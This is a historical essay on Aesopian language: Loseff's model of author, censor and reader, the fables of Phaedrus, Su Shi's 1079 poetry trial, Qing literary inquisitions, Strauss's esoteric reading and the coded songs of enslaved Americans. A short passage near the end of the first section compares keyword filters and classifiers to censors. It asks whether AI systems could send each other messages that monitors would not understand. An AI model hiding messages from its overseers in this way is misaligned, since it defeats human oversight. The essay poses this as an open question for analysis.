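# Aesopian language: censors, coded writers, and what their history predicts about AI filters and AI messages

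## What Aesopian language is and how it works

Aesopian language is writing or speech with a harmless surface meaning for a censor and a forbidden meaning for an informed reader. The censor can be any person, office or program that reads a message and can stop it, change it or punish the sender. The informed reader is the writer's intended reader, who has enough background to recover what was left unsaid. People who can publish what they like have little reason to write this way.

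Both the term and the most detailed theory of the practice are Russian. In *On the Beneficence of Censorship*, Loseff (1984) describes a literary system that lets author and reader communicate while hiding inadmissible content from the censor. He wrote Aesopian texts himself in the Soviet Union before he had to leave Leningrad in 1976. He writes about Russian literature, but the mechanism needs only a sender, a censor and a receiver, so it also applies to songs, letters, broadcasts and internet posts.

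### Where the name comes from

Aesop, the Greek teller of animal fables, was by tradition a slave. Educated Russians knew the fables from school and from Ivan Krylov's retellings. According to the usual view, which Loseff repeats, the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin brought the phrase "Aesopian language" into use in the 1860s. He explained it somewhat later, in sketches written between 1873 and 1884 and reprinted in a Soviet edition (Saltykov-Shchedrin, 1973). The narrator confesses to two slavish habits, writing in allegories and trembling. He blames the allegories on the censorship office that operated before the reforms of the 1860s. Writers responded to that office with allegories, he explains, and the public learned the art of understanding them. He says this produced a slavish manner of writing "which may be called Aesopian", full of reservations, omissions and other means of deception.

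Aesopian language had other names, including "a slave's way of speaking" and "cryptography". Loseff thinks "Aesopian language" prevailed mainly because a short adjective and a noun are easy to say in Russian. By 1907 a verse satirist could write just "Aesop" in a mass publication and expect readers to understand.

### No key and no codebook

A cipher replaces letters or words by a rule that anyone with the key can reverse exactly. The result usually looks like gibberish, so a censor who cannot read it can still tell that it contains a message. Steganography hides even the existence of the message. In an open code, a form of steganography, correspondents agree in advance that ordinary words have secret meanings, for instance that "dolls" means warships.

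An Aesopian text also passes for something ordinary, but its writer and readers have arranged nothing in advance and may never have met. The writer counts on readers to work out the meaning from what they know about the country, the date and the writer's situation. Loseff compares such a text to a folk riddle, which describes an object without naming it so that the listener will supply the name.

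Some early Soviet critics missed this. The Bolshevik Mikhail Olminsky wanted to compile a dictionary of Saltykov-Shchedrin's hidden meanings, a plan that Loseff calls naive. A poem by Nikolai Nekrasov shows why. In it, Nekrasov tells his country that he will die without seeing it free. The poem is dated 1861, the year the government emancipated the serfs and the liberal press announced an age of freedom. The critic Kornei Chukovsky pointed out that readers could infer from the date what Nekrasov could not say openly, that the reform had not brought freedom. With "1851" or even "1860" at the bottom, the same lines would have been ordinary civic verse. No word in the poem has a secret meaning, so a dictionary of coded words could not explain its message.

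Aesopian language can turn into a code when writers repeat a substitution so often that its meaning becomes fixed. Readers of *Satyricon*, a Russian humour magazine of the early twentieth century, learned to read "shah" as "tsar" and "Persia" as "Russia", and a censor can write down such equivalences too. Loseff was confident that writers would stay ahead because the devices look different each time somebody uses them, so he thought his book would hardly harm anyone still at work. Even so, he left out living Soviet writers unless they had repented or the authorities had already unmasked them. His caution suggests that exposure may ruin a particular use of a device even if the general method survives.

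### Author, censor and reader

Loseff borrows from information theory the idea that every channel carries noise, meaning disorder that interferes with the message. The censor's cuts are noise, but Loseff's argument rests on a more ordinary kind. Readers always expect part of a text to be clumsy, padded or irrelevant, because authors write imperfectly and readers do not follow everything.

He then imagines an ideal author, censor and reader. The ideal censor applies an official list of prohibitions and does not care whether the book is any good, since bad writing is a matter for critics. The model uses these symbols:

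| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, C, R | Author, censor, reader |
| T | The whole text |
| Tc | Matter that the censor permits |
| Tnc | Matter that the censor forbids |
| N | Noise: clumsiness, filler, irrelevance |
| Nae | The Aesopian utterance, which looks like noise to the censor and carries the forbidden matter |
| Nc | Permitted matter that the informed reader discounts as padding for the censor |

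The letters name parts of a text. They are not quantities, and the plus sign means only "together with". An author who takes no precautions gets this result:

**A: Tc + Tnc + N → C: removes Tnc → R: Tc + N**

The author submits a text that contains permitted material, forbidden material and some bad writing. The censor removes the forbidden material. The reader gets the rest, including the bad writing, which the censor left in because judging style is someone else's job.

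That indifference gives the author an opening, and in Loseff's account it is the only one:

**N = Tnc**

The equation means that the forbidden matter has to take the place of the noise. The author builds the text so that this matter reaches the reader but strikes the censor as a stylistic lapse, a digression or filler. Once disguised, it becomes Nae. A text may also contain everything at once:

**T = Tc + Tnc + N + Nae**

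In this version the author leaves some openly forbidden matter in place, just in case the censor nods, and should expect to lose it. The best outcome is different again. The informed reader turns the text inside out and treats the permitted matter as a smokescreen, so that Tc becomes Nc:

**A: Nc + Nae → C: removes 0 → R: Nc + Nae**

A text seldom passed the censor uncut with its full meaning clear to readers. When one did, Russian readers would ask how on earth it had got into print. One of Loseff's cases is a scholarly biography that censors approved for two editions, although readers could tell from its oddly chatty tone that history was a cover for the present. Authors could not usually write nothing but Nae, because a text made entirely of noise puts a censor on guard. So they usually needed some dull, permitted material, even if no informed reader cared about it.

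Real censors varied more than those in the model. Some belonged to the literary elite, including the novelist Ivan Goncharov. Loseff also notes that the rules changed. In some periods a Russian censor was responsible only for enforcing the letter of the prohibitions and was ordered not to consider other interpretations, while in others his main duty was to hunt for second and third meanings. The formulas describe the literal-minded censor well but are less useful for one who suspects every digression. In that case, how the writer builds the disguise matters more.

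### Screens and markers

A disguise that fools the censor may also fool the reader. Loseff therefore sorts the devices in an Aesopian text by what they do. Screens hide the forbidden meaning from the censor, and markers alert the informed reader to it.

A screen can cover a whole work or a single sentence. An author can disguise a parable about the present as a historical novel, an animal story or a translation from a foreign poet. The author can also pretend to write for one audience, such as children or literary scholars, while really writing for other readers. Within a sentence, almost any figure of speech can serve as a screen, and allegory, parody, omission and quotation are among the most common.

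A marker is often a small detail that is out of place. In a poem about a fourteenth-century Russian prince, Naum Korzhavin uses archaic turns of phrase as a screen, then describes the prince's path in life as "historically progressive". That was a stock formula of Soviet historians in Stalin's time, and a reader who recognised it knew to think of Stalin.

The same element can both screen and mark, because screening and marking are effects on particular readers. Bella Akhmadulina titled a poem "Saint Bartholomew's Night", after the massacre of French Protestants in 1572. A reader who takes the title literally expects a poem about sixteenth-century France, so the title screens the rest of the poem. But someone who has heard the name used for mass killing in general suspects from the title alone that the poem concerns Stalin's terror and the generation that grew up in it. Alexander Pushkin did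 something similar with "From Pindemonte", a title that presents his own poem as the work of an Italian. Nothing else in the poem is Italian, so readers may wonder why Pushkin attributed it to someone else.

### Deniability and common ground

Every marker needs an innocent explanation, or it becomes evidence against the writer. Loseff calls this property ambivalence and treats it as indispensable. Akhmadulina's poem shows how weak the innocent explanation can be. She writes of "the executed", which suits Stalin's victims better than those of 1572, whom the mob slaughtered more often than it executed, but the word could still refer to 1572. If she had written of a panel of judges sending Huguenots to labour camps, as a poet with no censor to fear might have done, no one could have pretended that the subject was France.

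By the same test, some figures of speech cannot be Aesopian. "Lenin behaved like a man-eater" fails because it states its meaning openly, but "the Moscow man-eater" might pass in the right context.

Deniability also protects the writer from a censor who understands the message. The formulas omit this case, because in them forbidden content gets through by looking like noise. Saltykov-Shchedrin describes censors who gnashed their teeth but felt powerless, because the whole public was in on the mystification. In the same sketch, the narrator argues at length with a friend called Glumov, who finally makes him admit that he invented Glumov as an excuse. If there is trouble, the narrator can say that Glumov got everything muddled. Glumov adds that the thought behind the article would have fitted into five or six lines. Writing this way was slow and wordy, and the excuse took up much of the space.

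Readers recognize the hidden meaning through common ground, the knowledge that they and the writer share and know that they share. A reader who notices something odd has to believe that the writer expected readers to notice it, and otherwise will put it down to bad writing. Loseff holds that a text is Aesopian only in the mind of such a reader. A foreigner who reads Akhmadulina's poem in translation may find a poem about childhood and cruelty, and will not be misreading it. Loseff adds that people who lived in the Soviet Union picked up the necessary background from daily life, while scholars abroad could hardly get it from published sources, partly because the censors had kept it out of them.

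Soviet censors lived in the same country as readers and shared much of this background. Loseff attributes their failures partly to gaps in their education, saying they could follow a plot or a moral but had not read enough to catch a subtext. This explanation may flatter writers, but together with the changes in the rules and Saltykov-Shchedrin's helpless officials, it suggests that an Aesopian text gets through when readers know something that the censor does not know, is not allowed to act on, or cannot prove.

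### A song about not wanting to leave

Loseff's most detailed example is a television broadcast that he describes from his own observation. On 7 November 1975, the anniversary of the October Revolution, Soviet television showed a holiday concert nationwide, with members of the government and the Communist Party elite in the audience. Iosif Kobzon, a popular Jewish singer, performed two or three recent hits and then "The birds are migrating", with words by Mikhail Isakovsky. In the lyric, the birds fly to faraway lands in search of summer, but the singer chooses to stay in his native land and needs no foreign sun. The cameras then showed the audience applauding, including the members of the government.

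The message, as Loseff decodes it, was that the Soviet government supported loyal Jews and that they did well in the Soviet Union. Jewish emigration was politically sensitive at the time.

The choice of song gave the signal. Concerts of this kind featured current hits, but this song had been popular in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and by 1975 people thought it trite and had half forgotten it. Loseff says the audience knew from the opening chords, before the first word, that something unusual was happening. He explains this with the semanticist Yu. Levin's theory of riddles, in which a riddle gets its point from a built-in contrast or from oddity, and the weaker one is, the stronger the other has to be. The contrast here, "a Jew, but one who does not want to leave", was weak because plenty of Soviet Jews were staying, but the strangeness of the song made up for it.

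To get the meaning, viewers had to undo a substitution. The hidden statement has the form "if a Jew is loyal, he is well off", and each part of it had a visible stand-in:

| On the screen | In the hidden statement |
|---|---|
| Kobzon | Jews in general |
| The words of the song | Loyalty |
| Applause from the leadership | Prosperity |

The "if" stayed in place, as did the details that narrowed the statement down, such as the country and the singer's profession. But another Jewish singer, such as Maya Kristallinskaya, would have served as well as Kobzon, and a medal or an admiring article in *Pravda* could have replaced the applause. A viewer who did not know that Kobzon was Jewish, or that Jews were trying to emigrate, would have seen only a man singing an old song about birds.

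In this case the state sent the hint, even though it controlled the channel and had no censor to evade. A hidden meaning therefore doesn't show that the sender is a dissident or weak. Soviet newspapers also hinted, because the official ideology barred them from publishing many facts plainly. Loseff describes a typical article that praises the progress of agriculture at length, then mentions near the end that "in certain areas" the supply of cattle feed is poorly organised. Experienced readers took this as a warning that meat would soon run short. With Kobzon, the state would presumably have had to admit in a plain announcement that many Jews wanted to leave.

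Loseff writes that millions of viewers understood at once and without effort. He knew that audience well, but this is his judgment, and he did not count anyone. The official intention is also inferred, from how neatly the singer, the song and the occasion fit together.

### False positives, filters and two questions about AI

Inference of this kind can also lead to over-reading, which means finding a forbidden meaning that the writer did not intend or that no one can show to be there. A Soviet children's magazine once printed a poem about a starling that flees the frost, lives well across the sea, and misses its friends and even the cat that used to hunt it. Adult readers took it to be about emigration. Loseff agrees, and he may be right, but starlings do fly south in the cold, so the poem may simply be about a bird.

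Censors also see hidden meanings that aren't there. Loseff retells an anecdote from the early nineteenth century about a censor who struck out a cookbook's instruction to give a cake "liberal heat". The censor knew that writers hid politics in harmless-looking books, and he took the word "liberal" as political. This is a false positive, a harmless text that a censor or filter wrongly flags. Nikolai Gogol satirized the same suspicion in his story "The Nose", where a newspaper clerk balks at a customer's peculiar advertisement. The clerk explains that a week earlier he accepted a notice about a runaway black poodle, which turned out to refer to the treasurer of some institution.

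Programs now do much of this work. A keyword filter blocks text that contains listed words or phrases. A classifier is a program trained to score a whole text for forbidden content. *The Third Place*, an online newsletter, describes a case from the Chinese internet that shows the weakness of keyword filters. Users wrote "harmonize" to mean "censor". When censors began to block that word, users switched to "river crab", which sounds much like it in Chinese. Blocking "river crab" would also block posts about actual crabs.

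A keyword filter resembles Loseff's ideal censor, who checks only for what is on a list of prohibitions. A classifier is closer to the official whose duty was to look for second meanings, and it may have learned much of what the informed reader knows. One question about AI is how well the record of human censors and coded writers predicts the performance of keyword filters and classifiers when companies use them to police language models, the AI systems that read and write text. The other is whether AI systems, as author and reader, could send each other messages that a human or program monitoring the exchange would read but not understand.

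## Fables, veiled speech and trials over hidden meaning before 1800

Saltykov-Shchedrin's remark about slavish habits had a Roman precedent. Phaedrus, who turned Aesop's fables into Latin verse in the first century CE, explains in the prologue to his third book why people invented the fable. He says that a slave, who risked punishment for any offence, "dared not say outright what he wished to say", so he put his feelings into made-up stories and passed them off as jokes. Phaedrus claims to have greatly expanded on Aesop's work, and adds that some of the subjects he chose brought disaster on him. He then names Sejanus, the feared commander of the emperor Tiberius's guard, as prosecutor, witness and judge.

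The chapter *Phaedrus*, on the website of Harvard's Center for Hellenic Studies, follows the traditional reading that Sejanus saw himself in the first two books and punished the poet, possibly with exile. Those books do contain fables about informers and unjust courts, and a jackdaw that dresses up in peacock feathers might be Sejanus. Phaedrus denies aiming at anyone, and writes that a man who takes a general moral personally will only expose his own bad conscience. This defence is clever because anyone powerful who complains about the fable has to admit that he resembles the animal in it.

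Champlin (2005), in *Phaedrus the Fabulous*, rejects nearly all of this biography. Only a heading in the manuscripts calls Phaedrus a freed slave, and he never calls himself one in the poems. Champlin reads the name in the prologue as "a Sejanus", meaning a monstrous judge, and finds no trial there. He also points out that in about 43 CE the philosopher Seneca wrote that no Roman had yet attempted Aesopic fables. If Seneca was right, Sejanus, who died in 31, cannot have punished Phaedrus for writing them. Other scholars reply that Seneca, then in exile on Corsica, may not have heard of Phaedrus or may have thought him too lowbrow to count. But Phaedrus also introduces his confession in this prologue by quoting Sinon, the Greek whose lies persuaded the Trojans to bring in the wooden horse, which is a reason to doubt that the confession is sincere.

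The prologue is therefore good evidence that a Roman author already thought of the fable as a slave's code, but not that slaves invented the form. Sumerian scribes wrote down similar fables long before Aesop.

Later in the century Quintilian, a teacher of rhetoric, set out the rule that such writing depends on. His *Institutio Oratoria* (translated by Harold Butler, 1920–22) describes a fashionable figure of speech in which the speaker makes the hearer suspect that he means something other than his words, and leaves the hearer to discover what it is. The real meaning is only hidden, whereas in irony it is the opposite of the words. Speakers use the figure when plain speech would be unsafe or improper, or because it gives more pleasure.

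Pupils practised for situations where it was unsafe to speak openly by attacking invented tyrants. In one exercise, a tyrant has given up power on terms that make it a capital offence to accuse him over his past. Quintilian tells the pupil to attack him as openly as he pleases, as long as the words are "susceptible of a different interpretation". The pupil has to avoid endangering himself, but he is free to offend the tyrant.

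This is an early form of what Loseff called ambivalence. But it protects a speaker only from a tyrant who cares about proof, and Quintilian's advice comes from a classroom where nobody was in danger. A Chinese trial of 1079 is a better test because part of the court file survives.

### The trial of Su Shi

Educated Chinese readers were used to finding politics in poems about the weather. Early commentators on the classical Odes had read a chilling north wind as oppressive government. Powers (2016), in *Speech*, quotes a complaint about such indirect writing from Bai Juyi, a ninth-century poet and official who wanted blunter criticism. Bai wrote that these poets speak of "this" and mean "that", and he asked who would be offended by such stuff. His own poem about an old charcoal seller describes palace envoys robbing the man of a cartload, and its subtitle names the system at fault.

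Su Shi (1037–1101), spelled Su Shih in older books, was a provincial governor who wrote poems about how the government's New Policies worked in practice. The minister Wang Anshi had introduced these reforms in the 1070s, and they included cheap "green sprout" loans so that farmers could buy seed in spring. In 1079 the Censorate, which investigated officials and did not license books, had Su arrested for slandering the court and its ministers. The Censorate was nicknamed the Crow Terrace, so historians call this the Crow Terrace Poetry Case.

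The surviving file consists mostly of Su's deposition, in which he explains his own poems. Creature and Creator's *Su Shi*, an online essay, reproduces one poem with his explanation. In the poem, country people hurry off with walking sticks and packed rice. Their borrowed money is soon gone, and their children pick up city speech because they spend half the year inside the walls. Su told the investigators that the borrowed money was the green-sprout loan, which people squandered in town as soon as they received it. He added that they now had to pay new levies on top of the usual taxes, so farm families' children were often in the cities, where they learned nothing but the accent.

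Su names no policy in the poem. A reader who had never heard of the loans would take it for a sketch of village life, but a reader in 1079 could hardly have missed the reference to borrowed money. Su's explanation fits the words so closely that the investigators probably did not have to invent it.

Su's accusers had to work harder to find hidden meaning in other poems. In one about the garden of Sima Guang, a retired opponent of the reforms, they insisted that the verbs "to mold and to smelt" referred to reshaping society. Another story concerns a poem about junipers, whose roots only the "dormant dragon" underground could know. A minister supposedly told the emperor that the emperor was the dragon in the sky, so Su must be appealing to a rival. The emperor answered that the poem was about junipers and had nothing to do with him. The story comes from the critic Ye Mengde, who was two years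 old in 1079, and it may have been embellished.

Cheang (1993), in *Poetry, Politics, Philosophy*, finds the prosecutors' case far-fetched for many of the poems but calls others undeniable satires on the incompetence of the reforms. The prosecutors' file thus mixed real hidden criticism with criticism they had probably read into the poems.

Hartman's *The inquisition against Su Shih* explains how the court sentenced Su on the basis of this reading. Under Song law, one set of officials investigated the facts and another applied the law. The investigation could not end without a signed confession. Su did not answer truthfully at first but later made a full declaration. An official from outside the Censorate then confirmed that Su did not want to change it, a safeguard against confessions obtained by torture.

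The legal officers had to find a law for each offence. An edict forbade using official letters of thanks to slander the government, as Su had done, but it set no penalty, so they used a general article against "doing what ought not to be done". They charged his early evasions separately. For the poems themselves, they cited a law against anonymous writings that slandered the court and a rule that reduced the penalty for people who confessed during an inquiry.

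The High Court of Justice concluded that Su should forfeit his office in place of two years of penal servitude. An amnesty of November 1079 cancelled that penalty, so the court recommended a full pardon. The head of the Censorate protested at once and called again for Su's execution. Emperor Shenzong compromised by banishing Su to Huangzhou, a small town on the Yangtze, where he had a nominal post and no part in government. In popular accounts, including the one in Creature and Creator, the court condemns Su to death and the emperor spares him. Hartman's version is more reliable, because two sources independent of the file record the High Court's decision.

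Su's village poem met Quintilian's condition, since its words allowed an innocent reading. This did not protect him, because the investigators could lock him up and question him until he supplied the other reading himself. An innocent reading protects a writer better when the censor has only the text.

The case also harmed Su's readers. Xu Yagui, in a Chinese essay on Su's friendships, writes that it implicated many people, and that the government demoted some and never gave others an important post again. In *南宋蘇集編纂考*, a Japanese study of early editions of Su's works, Harada (2014) dates the ban on Su's writings to 1094–97, when the court outlawed the works of every minister in his faction. The ban lapsed briefly around 1100, but persecution of the faction resumed in 1102.

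Su went on writing, and in his first poem from Huangzhou he laughs at himself for having been busy all his life "on account of my mouth". This could mean earning a living or, as Cheang points out, getting into trouble for what he said. Su adds that he is ashamed to be useless while still costing the government his pay, part of which came in used wine sacks. Cheang finds sarcasm beneath the thanks. Su may have learned to give his prosecutors less evidence, but no deposition exists for this poem, and the second meaning is Cheang's inference.

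### Over-reading as a weapon

Chinese rulers had long known that officials could manufacture this kind of offence. In an edict from the second century BCE, which Powers translates, Emperor Wen described commoners who cursed him and then denounced one another for it. Local officers treated the curses as treason and any objection to the charge as slander. The emperor called this entrapment and ordered that nobody should suffer for such words.

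Both parties used this method in Su's time. Ridgway (2023), reviewing Xiaoshan Yang's book on Wang Anshi's poetry, describes how Wang's opponents annotated his poems in search of damning evidence, much as Wang's supporters had done with Su's. In a 1059 poem about Wang Zhaojun, a palace lady whom a Han emperor married off to a nomad chief, Wang Anshi suggested that she may have been better off among people who valued her. Early critics praised the lines or were mildly uneasy about them. The interpretation changed after Jurchen invaders sacked the Song capital in 1126–27. The critic Fan Chong declared that those who deserted to the enemy were acting on what Wang, by then dead for forty years, had meant. Maoist critics used the same method in 1965 on a play about the Ming official Hai Rui.

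Over-reading became more deadly under the Qing, the Manchu dynasty that ruled China from 1644 to 1912. The rulers worried about their legitimacy among a Han Chinese majority, and according to China Media Project's *The CMP Dictionary*, their campaigns included book burnings and death sentences for more than a hundred people. Poets were at risk because they could hardly avoid the words "qing", which means clear or pure, and "ming", which means bright and was the name of the dynasty the Qing had replaced.

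In 1755 the Qianlong emperor objected to a line in which the official Hu Zhongzao wrote of weighing "the muddy and the clear". The emperor asked what sort of heart would put "muddy" in front of the dynasty's name, Qing, which means "clear". He had Hu beheaded. Chinese poets had used muddy and clear water for corrupt and honest conduct since antiquity, so the line by itself was probably harmless. Hu also belonged to a faction that the emperor wanted to break, so the emperor's reading of the line was probably mainly a pretext.

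The 1778 case of Xu Shukui is harder to judge. Xu, who was already dead, had written a couplet about hoping to spread his wings tomorrow morning and go to the pure capital, meaning heaven. The characters for "tomorrow morning" can also be read as "Ming dynasty", the pure capital could be the Qing capital, and the verb "go to" can mean "get rid of". Officials read the couplet as a wish to restore the Ming. Xu may have meant it that way, since other lines in his collection look like deliberate puns on the Ming. The officials dug up his body and mutilated it. The emperor also stripped another dead poet, Shen Deqian, of his honours for writing an admiring biography of Xu.

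After cases like these, a writer was not safe even if his work had no hidden meaning. He could only avoid subjects, words and acquaintances that might interest an informer, and he could not know what all of those were. The poet Gong Zizhen wrote in 1825 that scholars left the table in fear when talk turned to literary inquisitions, and wrote books only to earn their rice. A bitter line of verse can't show how common this was, but Gong knew the scholars he was describing. If he was right, far more people were silenced by the fear of being misread than were ever caught.

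### Strauss and reading between the lines

Historians can also read too much into a text, and the best-known argument over how far they should go concerns philosophers. Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who had left Germany and was teaching in New York, published "Persecution and the Art of Writing" in 1941. His premise, as the Lithuanian scholar Satkauskytė summarises it in *Poetikos negalimybė, arba Ezopo kalba semiotikos ir literatūros sociologijos akiratyje*, is that persecution cannot destroy independent thought or even prevent its public expression. Strauss concluded that many earlier philosophers had stated orthodox views openly and put their real opinions between the lines, where only careful readers would find them.

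Strauss imagines a historian in a totalitarian country who has come to doubt the official view. The government would gladly let him publish an attack on liberalism. He has to state the liberal position before attacking it, and he does so in a quiet, rather boring style, with many quotations and technical terms. Then, at the centre of the argument, he writes three or four lively sentences that put the liberal case better than its supporters ever did. The rest of the book attacks that case in the approved manner. The censor sees useful propaganda with some dull stretches, but a bright young reader notices the change of style and goes back to the passage.

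In Loseff's terms, the historian has wrapped a small Aesopian utterance in permitted padding. Strauss's method was controversial because he looked for such passages in books whose authors had been dead for centuries. He held that when a master of writing makes a blunder that would shame a schoolboy, it is reasonable to assume he made it on purpose. But he also required the interpreter to start from what the author explicitly says and to understand the plan of the whole work, and he ruled out reading between the lines where that would be less exact than a plain reading.

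The political theorist George Sabine, reviewing the book that grew out of the essay, wondered whether this was a workable rule or "an invitation to perverse ingenuity". Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, made a more specific criticism in 1969. Strauss had written that thoughtless men are careless readers. Skinner argued that this amounts to defining a careful reader as one who sees the hidden message, so that anyone who fails to see it disqualifies himself as a critic. Because a contradiction in the text counts as a signal, and a lack of contradictions can count as skilful concealment, it is also hard to think of a discovery that would force a determined Straussian to give up a reading.

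Strauss's limits answer only part of this, because somebody still has to decide which reading is more exact. In *Poetry and Its Historical Ground*, an essay on reading Chinese poems against their history, the critic Stephen Owen writes that "there is a gulf" between the plausible and the true. An interpreter can make a reading more and more plausible without learning whether the author had it in mind.

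Arthur Melzer, a political scientist sympathetic to Strauss, tried to bridge the gulf with a different kind of evidence. For *Philosophy Between the Lines* (2014), he collected statements from antiquity to the nineteenth century in which philosophers say that they or other philosophers wrote with a hidden meaning. Denis Diderot is one of the clearest witnesses. In 1755 he explained in the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work he edited, that an article could treat a national prejudice with respect and then use cross-references to send the reader to other articles that demolished it. He published this explanation where the censors could read it. He later told the Dutch philosopher François Hemsterhuis, more privately, that he had saved himself from intolerance by irony, generalities and obscurity.

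Melzer's collection is strong evidence that Strauss did not imagine the whole practice. It is a much weaker answer to Skinner, because an author who admits to hiding things has not said where. Diderot's statement gives historians a reason to follow the cross-references in the *Encyclopédie*, but it is no evidence that a slip in Plato has a hidden meaning. Some of the statements are also about other people's books, and philosophers had reasons to claim that a famous predecessor secretly agreed with them. Melzer himself argues that fear of persecution was only one motive. Some authors hid their views to protect society from dangerous truths, or to make students work things out. Such books may contain many hidden meanings without being Aesopian, since their authors were not trying to get past a censor.

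### What counts as evidence of a code

The dispute suggests a rough order of trust for claims that a text was coded:

| Rank | Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author's own statement | Direct knowledge of the intention | The author may be afraid, or boasting |
| 2 | Reports by contemporary readers | They had the background, and show that a meaning got through | They may have found something nobody put there |
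| 3 | Censors' files | Dated and detailed | They record suspicion, often with a motive behind it |
| 4 | Later interpretation | Can compare many texts and sources | The background is partly lost and the author cannot object |

An author's statement is the best evidence of hidden meaning only if he made it freely, and it is worth more if he identified the passage. Su's deposition, which comes from a censor's file, names the passages, but he made it in prison to men who wanted him dead. A reader has to check each explanation against its poem, and the one about borrowed money fits. Denials need the same care. If Phaedrus did mean Sejanus, he had good reason to deny it.

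Statements that authors make once the danger is over have the opposite bias. Satkauskytė warns that after the Soviet period both critics and writers could find political criticism in works where nobody had intended any. By then, a hidden protest reflected well on its author.

Contemporary readers rank above censors because they usually had less to gain from a particular answer. A whole group of readers can still be wrong, as the adults who read the Soviet starling poem may have been. A censor's file mostly proves what the censor saw. Satkauskytė mentions an editor in Soviet Lithuania who rejected a poem comparing fates to traffic lights because the red, yellow and green suggested the flag of independent Lithuania. Another poet's lines with the same colours got into print under the title "The Birth of Lithuania".

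Several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. A reader's diary and a censor's report that separately record the same interpretation are stronger evidence together than either is alone. When ten modern scholars follow one another, the later ones add little evidence to the first.

### Codes that left no record

Even perfect evidence about every known case would leave a selection problem. Historians know that a text was coded mainly because a censor caught it or because someone who knew about the hidden meaning revealed it. If neither happened, the text survives as an ordinary poem or letter, whether its intended readers understood the code or nobody did. Historians cannot tell these two cases apart, or tell either from a text that never had a second meaning.

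This can badly distort a success rate. Suppose writers produce 100 coded texts. Censors catch 10, writers explain another 10 in memoirs, and nobody ever mentions the code in the other 80. A historian who counts the known cases finds 20 coded texts and concludes that censors caught half, when they actually caught one in ten. The error can also run the other way. If the censors burn their files along with the books, and only the successful writers live to publish memoirs, almost every known code will seem to have worked.

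A count of prosecutions mixes writers who used real codes with innocent ones, as in the case of Hu Zhongzao's muddy water, and leaves out everyone who got away. The record is therefore better evidence of how particular codes worked, and what exposed them, than of how often codes succeeded.

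## Coded songs of enslaved Americans: what is documented and what was added later

Enslaved people in the American South sang within earshot of owners and overseers who could whip them for the wrong words. Their religious songs, known as spirituals, have a reputation as codes, based on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that singers used biblical words such as "Canaan" to mean freedom on earth as well as in heaven. Witnesses described this double meaning within about twenty years of hearing or using it. The second is that certain songs gave instructions for escape, or even a map. The best-known map song first appeared in print in 1928.

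### Canaan and the North

Frederick Douglass, later the most prominent black abolitionist, is the best witness to the double meaning because he sang the songs himself. In 1836, while enslaved near St. Michael's in Maryland, he planned an escape with five other young men. In his 1855 autobiography, he recalls that they kept singing a hymn about being bound for Canaan, the land God promised to the Israelites after their slavery in Egypt. By Canaan they meant the North: "We meant to reach the north", he explains. Another favourite had the line "Run to Jesus—shun the danger". To some singers it meant that they would soon die and go to heaven, but to Douglass's friends it meant that they would soon leave for a free state.

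Douglass was free when he wrote this, and he named both the words and their meaning. He lists the singing among the "many silly things" that could have given the group away, so he wasn't boasting about a clever code. His account is weaker evidence because he wrote it nineteen years after the events, in a book against slavery, and describes only one small group.

The hymns also played very little part in the planning and only expressed a hope that the whole group already shared. The men settled the details at secret meetings at night and on Sundays. They planned to take a canoe seventy miles up Chesapeake Bay on the Saturday before Easter and then walk towards the North Star. They also had what Douglass calls pass-words, an open code that an outsider could hear distinctly without learning anything certain. Douglass still refused to reveal the code in 1855.

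Constables arrested them on the morning they were due to leave. One of the captors already knew that Douglass had forged travel passes, and Douglass concluded that somebody had informed on them. William Freeland, whose farm several of them worked on, had probably heard the hymns more often than any other white man, but he did not believe they had meant to run away.

Other slaveholders were more suspicious. Douglass writes that they watched faces closely and investigated any unusual mood. They pretended to know the truth already and whipped a slave until he confessed, sometimes to things he had not done. A hymn's innocent meaning offered little protection under such interrogation, just as Su Shi's village scene had not protected him once investigators could question him.

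### The jailings in Georgetown

Thomas Wentworth Higginson, a white abolitionist, commanded a Union regiment of formerly enslaved men during the Civil War and wrote down their songs beside the campfires, sometimes in the dark. His *Negro Spirituals* (1867) reports that when the war broke out, the authorities in Georgetown, South Carolina, jailed black people for singing "We'll soon be free". In the song, freedom comes "when de Lord will call us home", which ordinarily means death. A drummer boy in the regiment told Higginson, "Dey tink de Lord mean for say de Yankees", meaning that the authorities took "the Lord" as code for the Union side.

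Higginson quotes the boy to explain why somebody thought the verse was symbolic, so "they" most naturally refers to the people who made the arrests. Straight after the lyrics, Higginson calls the suspicion "unfounded". Modern writers often quote the boy as if he were explaining what the singers meant. *Additional Materials for Teachers*, by the song researcher Joel Bresler, presents the remark as a well-documented case of double meaning. If Higginson was right, one of the most familiar proofs that spirituals were coded records a false positive.

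He may have been wrong. Although the song was older than the war and so was not composed about the Union army, he assumes that people sang it with more emphasis once the war began. Events can give old words a new meaning, as the date 1861 did for Nekrasov's poem. One verse, "We'll fight for liberty", needs little interpretation. Higginson did not witness the arrests and published his account about six years after them. His account is reasonable evidence that the arrests happened and of what the jailers feared, but much weaker evidence of what the singers meant.

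The next song in his collection, "Many Thousand Go", did come out of the war. It lists things the singers will have no more of, including the driver's lash, the mistress's call and the peck of corn rationed to slaves. The lyrics say all this openly. Higginson says that people sang the song in secret to avoid detection, and if white people could not hear it, the singers did not need to disguise its meaning.

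### Harriet Tubman's farewell

Harriet Tubman escaped from Maryland in 1849 and went back repeatedly to lead other people out. Sarah Bradford based *Scenes in the Life of Harriet Tubman* (1869) on interviews and wrote it to raise money for Tubman. Bradford says she confirmed facts with other people wherever she could and left out much that nobody could confirm.

In Bradford's telling, Tubman heard that men were coming to take her away that night, and she wanted to say goodbye without revealing her plan. The kitchen was too crowded for her to speak to a relative there. Outside, she met the man who was hiring her, known as "the Doctor", on his horse. She walked towards him singing that she was sorry to leave, and that she would "meet you in the mornin'" in the promised land across the Jordan. The Doctor rode past, stopped, and turned to stare at her. Tubman closed the gate, came back as if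 she had not latched it properly, waved to him and sang another verse before leaving.

Bradford adds that slaves generally sent such messages by singing, and that the uninitiated did not understand them. Bresler disagrees, saying that nobody on the plantation had a code for this. The historian Kate Larson told him that Tubman did not want everybody to know at once that she was fleeing. Larson thinks Tubman hoped her family would remember the song afterwards and work out what she had been telling them. If so, the song did not need a meaning that her relatives could understand and the Doctor could not, because she would be gone by the time any of them understood it.

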